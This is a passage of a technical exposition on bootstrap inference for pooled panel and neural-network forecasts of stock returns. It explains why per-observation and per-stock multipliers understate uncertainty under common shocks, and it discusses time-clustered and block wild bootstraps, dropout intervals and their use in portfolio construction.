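With one multiplier per observation, the bootstrap variance is the average squared residual divided by the number of observations, $100/120{,}000$, so the standard error is 0.029. Drawing residuals with replacement from the full set gives the same standard error. The 95% interval extends 0.057 points to either side of the estimate, which is about an eighth of the true standard error. If the estimate is normally distributed around its target, the interval contains the target only 10% of the time.

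The same failure occurs in regressions with several predictors. *Bootstrap for Panel Data Models* (Hounkannounon, 2008) analyzes a pooled linear regression on $N$ units over $T$ periods, where every period has its own shock. The true variance of the coefficient errors shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, but the variance under independent resampling shrinks in proportion to $1/(NT)$, so the bootstrap understates the variance more as the number of units grows.

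Giving each stock one multiplier for its whole history looks like an improvement, since it respects some of the panel's structure. It does worse. Every stock's history contains the same 240 common shocks, and the fitted mean has already absorbed their average. Measured from that average, the shocks sum to zero within each stock, exactly:

$$\sum_t (c_t - \bar c) = 0.$$

Only the idiosyncratic errors remain in the row sums, so the bootstrap variance is about $50/120{,}000$, the standard error is 0.020 and the coverage is 7%. Using the true errors would not fix this scheme. The row sums would then contain the shocks, but the 500 independent multipliers would average them out, and the standard error would typically be 0.029 again.

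Resampling whole stocks, outcomes and predictors together, fails for the same reason. Every resample contains 500 complete histories, so each of the 240 months appears exactly 500 times and the average common shock never changes. Yet this method is standard software advice. Sanchez's *Bootstrap with panel data*, a help page for the statistics program Stata, tells users to draw whole panels (units with all their observations) instead of individual records. This accounts for persistence within units but not for common shocks. The abstract of Hounkannounon's *Bootstrap for Panel Regression Models with Random Effects* (2008) states more generally that resampling only across units is not valid when periods have effects of their own.

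Effects that persist over time can also drop out of an uncertainty estimate. Petersen simulated firms with lasting firm effects and computed Fama–MacBeth standard errors, which come from running one regression per year and measuring how much the yearly slopes vary around their average. A firm effect shifts all the yearly slopes together, so it moves their average without adding to the variation. As firm effects rose from none to 75% of the variance of both predictor and error, the true standard error rose from 0.029 to 0.070 while the estimated one fell from 0.028 to 0.018. Similarly, when common shocks make up a larger share of a fixed total variance, the true uncertainty grows but intervals built with per-unit multipliers narrow.

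With one multiplier per month, the column sums keep the common shocks intact. The bootstrap variance is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{N}\right)\frac{T-1}{T} = 0.208,$$

and the standard error is 0.456, almost exactly the true 0.457. A multiplier of −0.8 turns a month in which the average stock fell 10 points short of its forecast into one in which it beat the forecast by 8, so the artificial months contain market-wide booms and crashes as the real ones do. This version is the time-clustered wild bootstrap. In a single sample its standard error is itself an estimate from 240 months of shocks, and it will typically be off by about 5%.

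| Multiplier | Standard error | 95% interval | Actual coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One per observation | 0.029 | ±0.06 | 10% |
| One per stock | 0.020 | ±0.04 | 7% |
| One per month | 0.456 | ±0.89 | 95% |

Other work with many linked series uses the same device. *High-Dimensional Forecasting in the Presence of Unit Roots and Cointegration* (2019) uses one multiplier for all series in a period because this directly preserves the links between them. *Limit Theorems for Factor Models* (2018) does the same in a test for factor models and notes that the analyst does not need to know what the links are. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026), which covers pooled neural networks with arbitrary links between assets, treats the $T$ dates as the independent sampling units, not the $N \times T$ observations.

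Resampling whole periods is not the right choice for every panel. In Petersen's simulation, errors were correlated within firms. Resampling whole firms, each with all ten of its years, gave a standard error of 0.0505, against a true value of 0.0508. Resampling single firm-years gave 0.0282.

### How small a common share does damage

The true variance of the pooled mean is $1 + (N-1)\rho$ times the variance under independent errors, which is the one the naive bootstrap reproduces. For the 500 stocks this ratio is 250.5, so the naive interval is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{250.5}$, or about 16. If the estimate is normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval has an actual coverage of

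$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1+(N-1)\rho}}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The next table evaluates this formula.

| Common share $\rho$ | 50 stocks | 500 stocks | 5,000 stocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 94% | 89% | 58% |
| 1% | 89% | 58% | 22% |
| 10% | 58% | 22% | 7% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 3% |

A common share of 1% gives the errors of two stocks a correlation of 0.01, which is too small to detect in a single pair from 240 months of data. With 500 stocks, it is still enough to cut coverage to 58%. These figures apply to forecasts that weight all stocks equally.

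Coverage does not depend on the number of periods. Doubling the sample from 20 to 40 years shrinks the true and naive standard errors by the same factor, so coverage stays at 10%. A simulation in *Joint Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Beta Regression for Panel Data* (2026), which models outcomes that are proportions, found the same pattern. When the panels were independent, every miscalibration faded as the series grew longer. When the panels were dependent and the method ignored this, the false-positive rate showed no sign of approaching its nominal level, even at 400 periods. Two standard errors that allow for dependence between panels fixed the problem.

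### A test on simulated stock returns

The arithmetic so far applies to an average, and a neural network is more complicated. Liao and colleagues checked the three multipliers on pooled networks with simulated returns, where the true expected return is known.

Their simulated market has 500 stocks, 240 months and 80 characteristics per stock. Each characteristic persists over time, with each new value equal to 0.7 times the old one plus a random disturbance. The simulation then replaces each value with the stock's rank among all stocks that month, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Three common factors drive returns, and their means, variances and correlations match those of the Fama–French market, company-size and value factors from January 2015 to December 2017. A stock's exposure to one factor is the product of its first two characteristics, its exposure to another is the average of its 80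 squared characteristics, and its exposure to the last is their median. Each stock also has idiosyncratic noise, which varies in size across stocks and accounts for half of the return variance of the median stock.

A pooled network with three layers of four neurons, trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data), forecasts next month's expected return on an equally weighted portfolio of all 500 stocks. For each simulated sample, the bootstrap generates 100 artificial data sets and retrains the network on each for 10 more epochs, starting from the fitted weights. The standard error is the distance between the quartiles of the 100 new forecasts, divided by 1.35 because the quartiles of a normal distribution are 1.35 standard deviations apart. A few extreme refits have little effect on this estimate.

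Over 1,000 simulated samples, Liao and colleagues divided each forecast's error by its estimated standard error. If the standard errors are right, these t-statistics should follow a standard normal distribution. They plotted four histograms, one for each way of getting the standard error:

- A closed-form formula, computed from a much simpler regression on five Fourier terms (sine and cosine waves), gave t-statistics that fit the normal curve well. The formula adds up each month's weighted residuals before squaring them, so it handles common shocks in the same way as per-month multipliers.
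- The bootstrap with one multiplier per month also fit well.
- The bootstrap with one multiplier per stock gave t-statistics spread far too widely, because it vastly understated the uncertainty.
- The bootstrap with one multiplier per stock and month, which is the naive version, failed in the same way.

The three bootstraps retrain the same network in the same way and differ only in the multiplier, so the differences in their results must come from the multiplier. In the running example, the t-statistics would have a standard deviation of about 16 with one multiplier per observation and 22 with one per stock, while the correct value is 1.

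The simulation is convincing evidence of the large failures but weaker evidence of the successes. Liao and colleagues show histograms but no coverage table, and a histogram that closely follows the normal curve could come from intervals with 95% coverage or with 92%. With 1,000 samples, a coverage rate would have had a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a table could have distinguished the two.

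The design also favours per-month multipliers. All exposures are positive because the characteristics lie between 0 and 1. The average of 80 squared characteristics and the median of the 80 values are nearly the same for every stock, so two of the three factors move all stocks by almost equal amounts. The simulated market therefore closely resembles the running example, and common shocks matter most for the equally weighted portfolio. The experiment does not test forecasts for single stocks, or for portfolios that hold some stocks and short others. The factor shocks are also unrelated from month to month. Correlation over time would make even the per-month intervals too narrow.

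### What the error does to decisions

Suppose the pooled model forecasts an excess return of 0.6 points for next month. With the correct standard error, the t-statistic is 1.3 and the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 1.5, so the data are compatible with an expected return of zero. With the naive standard error, the t-statistic is 21 and the interval runs from 0.54 to 0.66, so an analyst would regard the forecast as nearly certain.

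Even if the true expected return were zero, the naive interval would exclude zero in 90% of samples, and the analyst would report a significant gain about as often as a significant loss.

The width of the interval can also determine how much money to commit. Liao and colleagues study an investor who assumes the worst expected return inside the interval. For a single risky asset, an ordinary investor would hold a share of wealth equal to $\hat z/(\gamma\sigma^2)$, where $\hat z$ is the forecast, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the asset's return and $\gamma$ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The cautious investor moves the forecast towards zero by the half-width of the interval, $q$, and holds nothing if the interval contains zero:

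$$\omega = \operatorname{sgn}(\hat z)\,\frac{\max(|\hat z| - q,\, 0)}{\gamma\sigma^2}.$$

For example, the monthly return on the equally weighted portfolio of the 500 stocks has a standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points. With $\gamma = 3$, an investor who ignores estimation error puts 40% of wealth into this portfolio. Under the cautious rule, the share is zero with the correct 95% interval and 36% with the naive one. A 95% interval is a demanding standard for an investment, but there is a similar gap at 50%, where the correct interval gives a share of 19% and the naive one 39%. With the naive interval, the cautious rule therefore invests almost as much as the rule that ignores estimation error.

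Liao and colleagues applied the cautious rule to the 500 largest US stocks with sufficiently long histories from 1983 to 2021, using 50% intervals and the larger of their two valid standard errors. In the median month, the rule set 71% of the portfolio weights to zero. The portfolio's largest fall from a peak was 27%, against 68% for the portfolio that ignored forecast uncertainty. Much of that protection comes from investing less, since the average annual excess return also fell, from 30% to 11%. The Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by its standard deviation, is a fairer comparison, and it rose only from 1.15 to 1.24.

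### Warning signs

An analyst who has inherited a set of bootstrap intervals, or who isn't sure what a software package resamples, can check for several signs that the intervals don't account for a common shock.

The naive intervals shrink as units are added, which can be checked quickly by recomputing them on a random quarter of the stocks. In the running example, going from 125 stocks to 500 halves the naive standard error, from 0.058 to 0.029, while the correct one barely changes, from 0.458 to 0.457. Halving is correct if the errors are unrelated, so the residuals must also be examined before concluding that the intervals are too narrow. Petersen found a similar problem with firm effects as years are added. When these effects made up half the variance of both the predictor and the error, the ordinary standard error was 30% too small with five years of data per firm and 73% too small with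 fifty.

The t-statistics are implausibly large. For the average return on a portfolio, the t-statistic is roughly the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a t-statistic of 21 from 20 years of data implies a Sharpe ratio of 4.7. In Liao and colleagues' data, the equally weighted portfolio of large stocks had a Sharpe ratio of 0.69, and their best strategy reached 1.51 before trading costs. In other fields, the analyst can similarly ask whether anyone who knows the subject would believe that 240 months of data can estimate the quantity so precisely.

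Period averages of the residuals lie far from zero. In the example, the monthly averages over 500 stocks have a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 0.45 if the errors were independent. The analyst can also check the bootstrap without retraining, by generating one artificial data set and comparing its monthly average errors with the real ones. In about 19 of the 240 real months, the average stock falls at least 10 points short of its forecast. In the naive artificial data, such a month would be 22 standard deviations from zero and never happens. Residual averages near zero are reassuring only if the residuals come from held-out periods.

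Forecasts from different parts of the sample differ by much more than the naive intervals imply. If the analyst fits the model once to the first ten years and once to the last ten, the two pooled means will typically differ by about 0.9 points, whereas the naive standard errors imply a difference of about 0.06. The expected return may have changed between the two decades, but an interval of ±0.06 would still overstate how much can be learned from the data about next month. Splitting the stocks at random instead of splitting the months would hide the problem, because both halves went through the same 240 shocks. Their means will agree to within about 0.04 points, and the naive interval will appear to be accurate.

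## Resampling whole periods for a pooled neural network

In the simulation by Liao and colleagues, the bootstrap worked when all stocks in a month shared one multiplier. A theorem in the same paper shows why. The error of a pooled network's forecast is approximately an average of the common shocks in the sample, so a bootstrap that varies those shocks month by month reproduces nearly all of the error. The theorem also leads to a second standard error that requires no retraining.

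### The forecast error as an average of shocks

The theorem starts from a factor model of returns:

$$y_{i,t} = \alpha(x_{i,t-1}) + \beta(x_{i,t-1})' f_t + u_{i,t}.$$

Here $f_t$ contains the month's returns on a few common factors, such as the market as a whole. The stock's exposures $\beta$ measure how strongly it responds to each factor, and $\alpha$ is any expected return that the exposures do not explain. Both are unknown functions of the stock's characteristics. Each factor return has a mean $\lambda$, the price of risk, and a surprise $v_t = f_t - \lambda$. Regrouping the terms gives the regression model that the network fits:

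$$y_{i,t} = \underbrace{\alpha(x_{i,t-1}) + \beta(x_{i,t-1})'\lambda}_{g(x_{i,t-1})} + \underbrace{\beta(x_{i,t-1})'v_t + u_{i,t}}_{e_{i,t}} .$$

The same surprise $v_t$ appears in the error of every stock. Let $\hat z$ be the forecast for a portfolio and $z$ its true expected return. Liao and colleagues prove that

$$\hat z - z = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} B_{t-1}\,v_t + \text{remainder}, \qquad B_{t-1} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\zeta(x_{i,t-1})\,\beta(x_{i,t-1})'.$$

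The weighting function $\zeta$ depends on the portfolio and on how the characteristics are distributed across stocks. The remainder contains the idiosyncratic errors, which average out over all $N \times T$ observations, and it shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt T$. The leading term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ however large $N$ is, and it is normally distributed in large samples.

If the mix of characteristics is about the same every month, $B_{t-1}$ is close to the portfolio's own current exposure, and the forecast error is roughly that exposure times the average surprise over the sample. For example, if the market returned 0.4 points a month more than its long-run mean over the sample, the forecast for a portfolio with exposure 1 is about 0.4 points too high.

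In the panel of 500 stocks over 240 months, every stock has an exposure of 1 to a common shock with a standard deviation of 7.07 points. The theorem gives a standard error of $7.07/\sqrt{240} = 0.46$ points, as before. The standard error would be 0.68 points for a group of stocks with an exposure of 1.5 and 0.23 points for a group with an exposure of 0.5.

### Why the type of model does not matter

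The theorem gives the same limiting distribution for a neural network and for a Fourier-series regression, which is ordinary least squares on sine and cosine waves of the predictors. This is surprising because the two methods fit functions in very different ways. The proof relies on the Riesz representer.

A forecast concerns the fitted function at one point, $x_{\text{new}}$, whereas least squares controls averages over the whole sample. The representer turns the value at the point into an average:

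1. For a suitable class of functions, there is one fixed function $m$ such that, for every $h$ in the class, $h(x_{\text{new}})$ equals the average of $h(x)\,m(x)$ over the data. The Riesz representation theorem guarantees that $m$ exists. For straight lines, the household's five weeks and a forecast at $x = 6$, it is $m(x) = 1 + 1.5(x - 3)$, which takes the values −2, −0.5, 1, 2.5 and 4. The fitted line takes the values 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. The five products add up to 80, and their average is 16, the forecast.
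2. Apply this to the estimation error $\hat g - g$. Its value at $x_{\text{new}}$ is the average of $(\hat g - g)\,m$ over the data.
3. The fitted function minimises the squared error, so adding or subtracting a little of $m$ cannot improve the fit. This is possible only if the residuals, weighted by $m$, average zero. Each residual equals $e - (\hat g - g)$, so the weighted average of $\hat g - g$ must equal the weighted average of the true errors $e$.
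4. Combining these steps gives

$$\hat g(x_{\text{new}}) - g(x_{\text{new}}) \approx \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i,t} m(x_{i,t-1})\,e_{i,t}.$$

The forecast error is therefore a weighted average of the errors in the data. For the household, dividing the values of $m$ by five gives −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the same weights as in the hand calculation of the forecast. For a portfolio, the weighting function $\zeta$ is the sum of the stocks' representers, each multiplied by the stock's portfolio weight. Averaging $\zeta$ times the exposure function over stocks gives the value of that function at the portfolio's current characteristics, so $B_{t-1}$ is close to the portfolio's exposure.

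The proof uses one representer for a class that contains both the networks and the Fourier series, so forecasts from either method have the same weights. The squared-error loss determines the result.

For networks, the third step holds only approximately. The sum of two small networks is generally a larger network, so adding a little of $m$ to the fitted network may give a function outside the class. Liao and colleagues assume that a network of the permitted size can reproduce this function almost exactly. Training must also nearly minimize the squared error. Their result allows mild penalties on the size of the network's weights, but a strong penalty such as the Lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero, would bias the forecast and change its distribution.

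The network is still useful even though a Fourier regression has the same limiting distribution, because the theorem applies only to the random part of the error. With many predictors, a Fourier regression approximates a complicated function less well than a network does, so its forecasts have more approximation bias.

### The time-clustered wild bootstrap

The procedure follows from the theorem:

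1. Train the network on the real panel. Keep the forecast $\hat z = \sum_i w_i\,\hat g(x_{i,T})$, where $w_i$ are the portfolio weights, and the residuals $\hat e_{i,t}$.
2. Draw one multiplier $\eta_t$ for each period from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Compute new outcomes for all units, $y^*_{i,t} = \hat g(x_{i,t-1}) + \hat e_{i,t}\,\eta_t$, and leave the predictors unchanged.
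4. Train the network on the new outcomes and compute the forecast $\hat z^*$ for the same portfolio.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. Find the distance $q$ that 95% of the gaps $|\hat z^* - \hat z|$ do not exceed. The interval is $\hat z \pm q$.

In the small panel of three stocks over four months, suppose the monthly multipliers are 0.5, −1.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The month 2 residuals of −4, −3 and −5 become 4.8, 3.6 and 6.0. The new errors sum to 9, 14.4, 1.8 and −10.8 by month and to 14.4 in total, so the refitted mean is 1.2 points above the original.

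To show that the interval is valid, Liao and colleagues apply the argument with the representer again, this time to the artificial data, where $\hat g$ is the truth. The gap between the refitted forecast and the original is approximately

$$\hat z^* - \hat z \approx \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\zeta(x_{i,t-1})\,\hat e_{i,t}\right).$$

The bracketed sum over stocks stays intact because the whole month has the same multiplier. It estimates $B_{t-1}v_t$, that month's contribution to the real forecast error. The gaps therefore have nearly the same distribution as the real error, and the interval's coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows. The proof covers networks trained fully on each artificial data set, but not the ten-epoch refits used in the paper's simulation and stock application.

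The same set of refits works for every stock and portfolio, because each refitted network can forecast any of them. For a portfolio, or for the difference between two portfolios, the analyst should compute the combined forecast in each refit and then take the quantile across refits. Combining separate intervals afterwards ignores the correlation between the forecast errors. For example, the forecasts for stocks with exposures of 1.5 and 1 have standard errors of 0.68 and 0.46, and the same shocks drive both errors. The difference between the forecasts has a standard error of only 0.23, whereas treating the two errors as unrelated would give 0.82.

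The number of refits limits the precision of $q$. With 100 refits, a 95% quantile has a standard error of roughly 10% of its value, and halving that error takes 400 refits.

### A standard error without retraining

Since the network and the Fourier regression have the same limiting distribution, the regression's standard error can stand in for the network's. A Fourier forecast is a weighted sum of the outcomes, with weights

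$$a_{i,t} = \Bigl(\sum_j w_j\,\Phi(x_{j,T})\Bigr)'\Bigl(\sum_{j,s}\Phi(x_{j,s-1})\Phi(x_{j,s-1})'\Bigr)^{-1}\Phi(x_{i,t-1}),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the list of sine and cosine terms for an observation. The standard error is

$$\widehat{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{i,t}\,\hat e_{i,t}\Bigr)^2}.$$

The weights $a_{i,t}$ come from the Fourier regression, and the residuals and the forecast come from the network. A 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Liao and colleagues prove that this interval also has the right coverage in large samples. The conditions are somewhat stronger than those for the bootstrap, because the Fourier regression must also approximate the true function well.

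If the model is only a constant, every weight is $1/(NT)$, and the formula gives $\sqrt{648}/12 = 2.12$ for the panel of three stocks, the same as the bootstrap with one multiplier per month. For the household, which has one meter and a straight-line model, the formula gives 1.14, the same as the wild bootstrap. The formula and the bootstrap agree exactly whenever the forecast is a fixed weighted sum of the outcomes. They can differ for a network, because the network responds to changes in the outcomes differently from the Fourier regression.

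Liao and colleagues advise researchers to compute both the formula and bootstrap standard errors as a check and, where caution is appropriate, to use the larger. They describe their empirical results as qualitatively similar under the two methods, but the interval widths seem to have differed noticeably. With 50% intervals for the 500 largest stocks, the cautious investor's portfolio had an annual standard deviation of 9.2% with the formula and 13.1% with the bootstrap. The larger positions in the bootstrap portfolio suggest that the bootstrap intervals were usually narrower. Ten epochs may have moved the refitted networks less than full training would have.

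If both standard errors are valid and each has unrelated noise of 10%, choosing the larger one overstates the standard error by only about 6% on average. Agreement between them is weak reassurance, because both methods use the same residuals and treat the months as independent. If shocks persisted, both standard errors would be invalid.

### Where the assumptions strain

The proofs require the shocks to be independent from one month to the next, with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Monthly stock returns violate both assumptions. Turbulent months tend to cluster, but this does little harm because the wild bootstrap leaves each month's residuals in place. Crashes such as October 1987 are more extreme than a normal distribution would produce, and a few such months can account for much of the estimated variance, which makes the standard error noisy. Correlation between successive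 shocks is the most harmful violation. It is weak in monthly stock returns but strong in many other panels, such as yearly company accounts.

The proofs also assume that shocks are unrelated to past, present and future predictors. Stock characteristics violate this assumption. Momentum, for example, is a stock's past return, so a shock this month changes next month's momentum. The bootstrap omits this feedback because its artificial returns never affect later characteristics. Ranking the stocks on each characteristic every month limits the problem, since a shock that lifts all stocks equally doesn't change their ranks, but a shock that favours one type of stock does. The simulation by Liao and colleagues does not test the effect of this feedback, because its characteristics evolve independently of returns.

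The proof also requires predictors to be independent across stocks so that sample averages can be replaced with expected values. Firms in the same industry have similar characteristics, so 500 real stocks cover fewer combinations of characteristics than 500 unrelated ones would, which makes the approximation less accurate. A predictor with the same value for every stock, such as an interest rate, violates the assumption outright.

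The interval's meaning depends most on the assumption that the price of risk is constant. If investors demand a higher reward for risk in some years than in others, the function $g$ changes over time. Unless its predictors track that change, a pooled network estimates an average over the sample, and the interval is for this average rather than for next month's expected return.

Suppose the expected monthly return on the 500 stocks is 1.5 points in turbulent years and 0.3 points in calm years, and the two kinds of year are equally common. The pooled forecast centres on 0.9, which is always 0.6 points from the current expected return. With 240 months of data, a 95% interval contains next month's expected return only about 74% of the time. With 480 months this falls to 54%, because the extra data narrows the interval around 0.9.

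Long samples of stock returns seem to have this problem. In *Robust Stock Index Return Predictions Using Deep Learning*, Jagannathan, Liao and Neuhierl designed a method for forecasts over short horizons because predictions of the overall market from long panels are unstable. They train networks on the cross-section of stocks and derive a separate standard error for the resulting forecast. This avoids pooling decades of data but, unlike a pooled network, requires the analyst to estimate the unobserved factors.

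### A Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis describes uncertainty about the network's weights with a probability distribution. The analyst chooses a prior distribution and updates it with the data to obtain a posterior. The spread of the forecasts under the posterior measures their uncertainty. The exact posterior of a neural network is too complicated to compute, so Allena (2020), in *Confident Risk Premiums and Investments using Machine Learning Uncertainties*, approximates it with dropout.

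Dropout, a common technique against overfitting, switches off a random subset of the neurons at each training step. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed that training a network this way approximates a Bayesian analysis with normal priors on the weights. To measure uncertainty, Allena keeps dropout on after training and computes 100 forecasts, each with a different random subset of neurons switched off. The variance of these forecasts is the estimated variance. This takes almost no extra computing time because it requires no retraining.

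For portfolios, Allena switches off the same neurons for all stocks in a given draw. All stocks' forecasts come from one network, so an error in its weights affects many of them at once. Separate draws for each stock would let these errors cancel in the portfolio and understate its uncertainty. Shared draws preserve the correlations between the forecasts, and Allena uses them to estimate the variance of portfolio forecasts.

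However, correlated forecasts are different from correlated return errors. Allena's February 2022 draft uses ordinary normal priors, although Liao and colleagues credit Allena with a new prior that allows for strong dependence between stocks. The draft derives its standard errors for return errors that are uncorrelated across stocks and months. In its large-sample theory, uncertainty shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{NT}$, the same rate as for the naive bootstrap.

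Allena tested the method with common shocks in a simulation of 200 stocks and 60 months of training data. The 95% intervals contained the true expected return 98.6% of the time when returns were linear in the characteristics and 95.2% when they were non-linear. But the exposures in this simulation range from −1 to 1 and average zero across stocks, so the factors raise some stocks' returns and lower others' by about the same amount, and no shock moves the whole market. The results are also for single-stock intervals, whereas market-wide shocks matter most for diversified portfolios.

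Estimates for real industry portfolios suggest that this gap is important. Among 48 US industries, Allena reports the lowest average standard error for financial firms, at 0.032 percentage points a month. Their forecast is 1.39 points, which gives a t-statistic of 43. The longest training sample in the study covers 47 years, so a true t-statistic of that size would imply an annual Sharpe ratio of about 6.

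In the data of Liao and colleagues, an equally weighted portfolio of 500 large stocks had a monthly standard deviation of 4.4 points. Under the $1/\sqrt T$ rule, that implies a standard error of roughly 0.19 points over 47 years (564 months), nearly six times what Allena reports for financial firms.

The width of a dropout interval also depends on the share of neurons that the analyst switches off. Allena chooses this share to minimise forecast errors on held-out data, which does not guarantee that the intervals have the right width.

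### Portfolios that use the intervals

Liao and colleagues applied their two methods to US stocks from 1955 to 2021, with an average of about 3,660 stocks a month and 123 characteristics. They trained the first network on 1955–1972, tuned it on 1973–1982 and tested forecasts from 1983 onwards, retraining every year with a longer sample. The networks had three hidden layers with 32, 16 and 8 neurons.

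With many stocks, their cautious investor chooses the portfolio weights $\omega$ by solving

$$\min_{\omega}\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\omega'\Sigma\,\omega - \sum_i \omega_i\,\hat z_i + \sum_i q_i\,|\omega_i| ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the returns, $\gamma$ is again the aversion to risk and $q_i$ is the half-width of stock $i$'s interval. This is a Lasso problem in which a stock with a less certain forecast has a larger penalty. The next table gives the annual Sharpe ratios from 1983 to 2021, using the larger of the two standard errors for each interval.

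| Largest stocks | Equal weights | Ignoring uncertainty | 25% intervals | 50% intervals | 75% intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.69 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 750 | 0.68 | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 1.46 | 0.95 |

Intervals of 25% and 50% improved the Sharpe ratio in all three groups, and 75% intervals lowered it, probably because they set about 90% of the weights to zero in the median month. A Sharpe ratio of 1.15 over 39 years has a standard error of about 0.16. Differences between similar portfolios are estimated more precisely, but the paper does not test whether the differences it reports could be due to chance. The results also depend on the choice of standard error. For the 500 largest stocks, the bootstrap standard error alone gave Sharpe ratios of 1.15, 1.10 and 1.02 with the three interval levels, no better than ignoring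 uncertainty.

The intervals were more useful for picking stocks to buy. Liao and colleagues compared two funds that hold the 500 stocks with the highest forecasts. One chooses from all stocks, and the other only from those whose forecast is significantly above zero after a correction for testing many stocks at once. The Sharpe ratio was 1.17 without the significance test and 1.40 with it. Excluding the smallest quarter of firms by market value, the ratios were 0.93 and 1.10. Liao and colleagues caution that the characteristics were particularly successful predictors in this period, so the comparisons between strategies are more informative than the Sharpe ratios themselves.

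Better portfolios are not evidence that the intervals have correct coverage. Nobody observes the true expected return of a real stock, so nobody can count how often an interval contains it. Portfolio returns are also a poor indirect check. If every standard error were half its correct size, a nominal 95% interval would cover its target only 67% of the time, and a nominal 50% interval would have the width of a 26% interval. In the table, moving from 50% to 25% intervals changes the Sharpe ratio by at most 0.08, so an error that large would barely affect the investor's results.

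Information about which forecasts are less certain than others helps the portfolio, as do smaller positions in general. In a test of the dropout method, Allena sorted US stocks by forecast return from 1987 to 2016, bought the top tenth and sold short the bottom tenth. Keeping only the tenth of stocks in each group with the largest forecasts relative to their standard errors raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.50 to 1.75 with equal weights and from 0.90 to 1.09 with weights based on market value. The standard errors were therefore informative about individual stocks, even though those for industry portfolios look several times too small.

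## Errors that are correlated over time

The time-clustered wild bootstrap draws an independent multiplier for each month, so it preserves the correlation between stocks' errors within a month but not across months. This is inadequate for year-ahead stock forecasts, even though stocks' monthly shocks are nearly uncorrelated over time.

### Where the correlation comes from

Forecasts several periods ahead have correlated errors even when the model is right. Suppose an analyst forecasts each month how much a stock will return over the next twelve months. The outcomes that start in January and February share eleven months, so a crash in June lowers both. If monthly returns are unrelated, outcomes that start $h$ months apart have a correlation of $1 - h/12$. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (Lee, 2026) gives the same arithmetic for trailing averages, where 36-month averages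 one month apart have a correlation of 35/36 even when past returns don't help predict the next one.

Errors can also be correlated over time because the model omits something that persists. A model that forecasts a household's electricity use from the weather alone will tend to underpredict throughout a relative's month-long stay. If last week's error helps to predict this week's, the first remedy is to improve the model, for example by adding last week's use to the predictors, which also makes the forecast more accurate.

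Some shocks, such as a recession or a rise in energy prices, affect most firms for several quarters. Chiang and colleagues found this persistence in company data. Lagged outcomes can absorb part of these shocks, but a pooled network that uses only firm characteristics has no predictor that captures them.

### What one multiplier per month leaves out

The panel of three stocks over four months had monthly residual sums of +18, −12, +6 and −12, and one multiplier per month gave a standard error of 2.12. Suppose the same months came in the order +18, +6, −12, −12, with two positive months followed by two negative ones. One multiplier per month still gives 2.12, because the sum of the squares does not depend on the order. If the first two months share one multiplier and the last two share another, the two-month totals are +24 and −24, and the standard error rises to $\sqrt{1{,}152}/12 = 2.83$.

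In the panel of 500 stocks over 240 months, let the common shock now have an autocorrelation of $\phi = 0.5$. Half of each month's shock carries over into the next, and its variance stays at 50. The variance of the pooled mean becomes approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) \approx \frac{\sigma_c^2}{T}\cdot\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi} + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{NT}.$$

The new factor is 3, so the 240 months contain about as much information as 80 unrelated ones, and the true standard error rises from 0.46 to 0.79. A bootstrap that draws one multiplier per month still estimates it at about 0.45, and the coverage of its 95% interval falls to about 74%. As with the naive bootstrap, extra years of data do not improve the coverage.

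The problem is worse when outcomes overlap. For twelve-month returns recorded every month, the monthly multipliers understate the variance by a factor of 12, even if the monthly shocks are unrelated. The standard error is then 3.5 times too small, and a nominal 95% interval has about 43% coverage.

As with Petersen's formula for firm effects, the correlation of the errors matters only in combination with the correlation of the predictors. If a predictor has an autocorrelation of $\phi_x$ and the errors one of $\phi_e$, the variance of its slope rises by a factor of

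$$\frac{1+\phi_x\phi_e}{1-\phi_x\phi_e}.$$

With $\phi_e = 0.5$, the factor is 1 for a predictor whose values are unrelated from month to month and 2.8 for an interest rate with an autocorrelation of 0.95. In a pooled network, each month's contribution to the forecast error is the common surprise times the weight $B_{t-1}$. This weight hardly changes over time when the predictors are ranks, so persistent shocks affect the forecast almost in full.

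### Multipliers that last for a block

The smallest change to the time-clustered wild bootstrap is to let neighbouring months share a multiplier:

1. Train the network and keep the residuals, as before.
2. Divide the 240 months into 20 blocks of 12 consecutive months.
3. Draw one multiplier for each block, and multiply every stock's residual in every month of the block by it.
4. Retrain the network on the new outcomes, and repeat.

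This is the block wild bootstrap, which Yeh proposed in 1998 for a regression with one predictor. In the running example it gives a typical standard error of 0.72, which implies coverage of about 93%.

Djogbenou, Gonçalves and Perron (2015), in *Bootstrap inference in regressions with estimated factors and serial correlation*, prove that the method works for linear regressions whose predictors are factors estimated from many series. The blocks must get longer as the sample grows, but more slowly than $\sqrt T$, and the dependence between errors must die out as the time between them grows. The proof by Liao and colleagues for pooled networks assumes independent months, so it does not cover blocks, but its main idea still applies. If the forecast error is approximately an average of monthly surprises, a bootstrap has to reproduce the variance of that average, and blocks of multipliers do this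 when the surprises are correlated.

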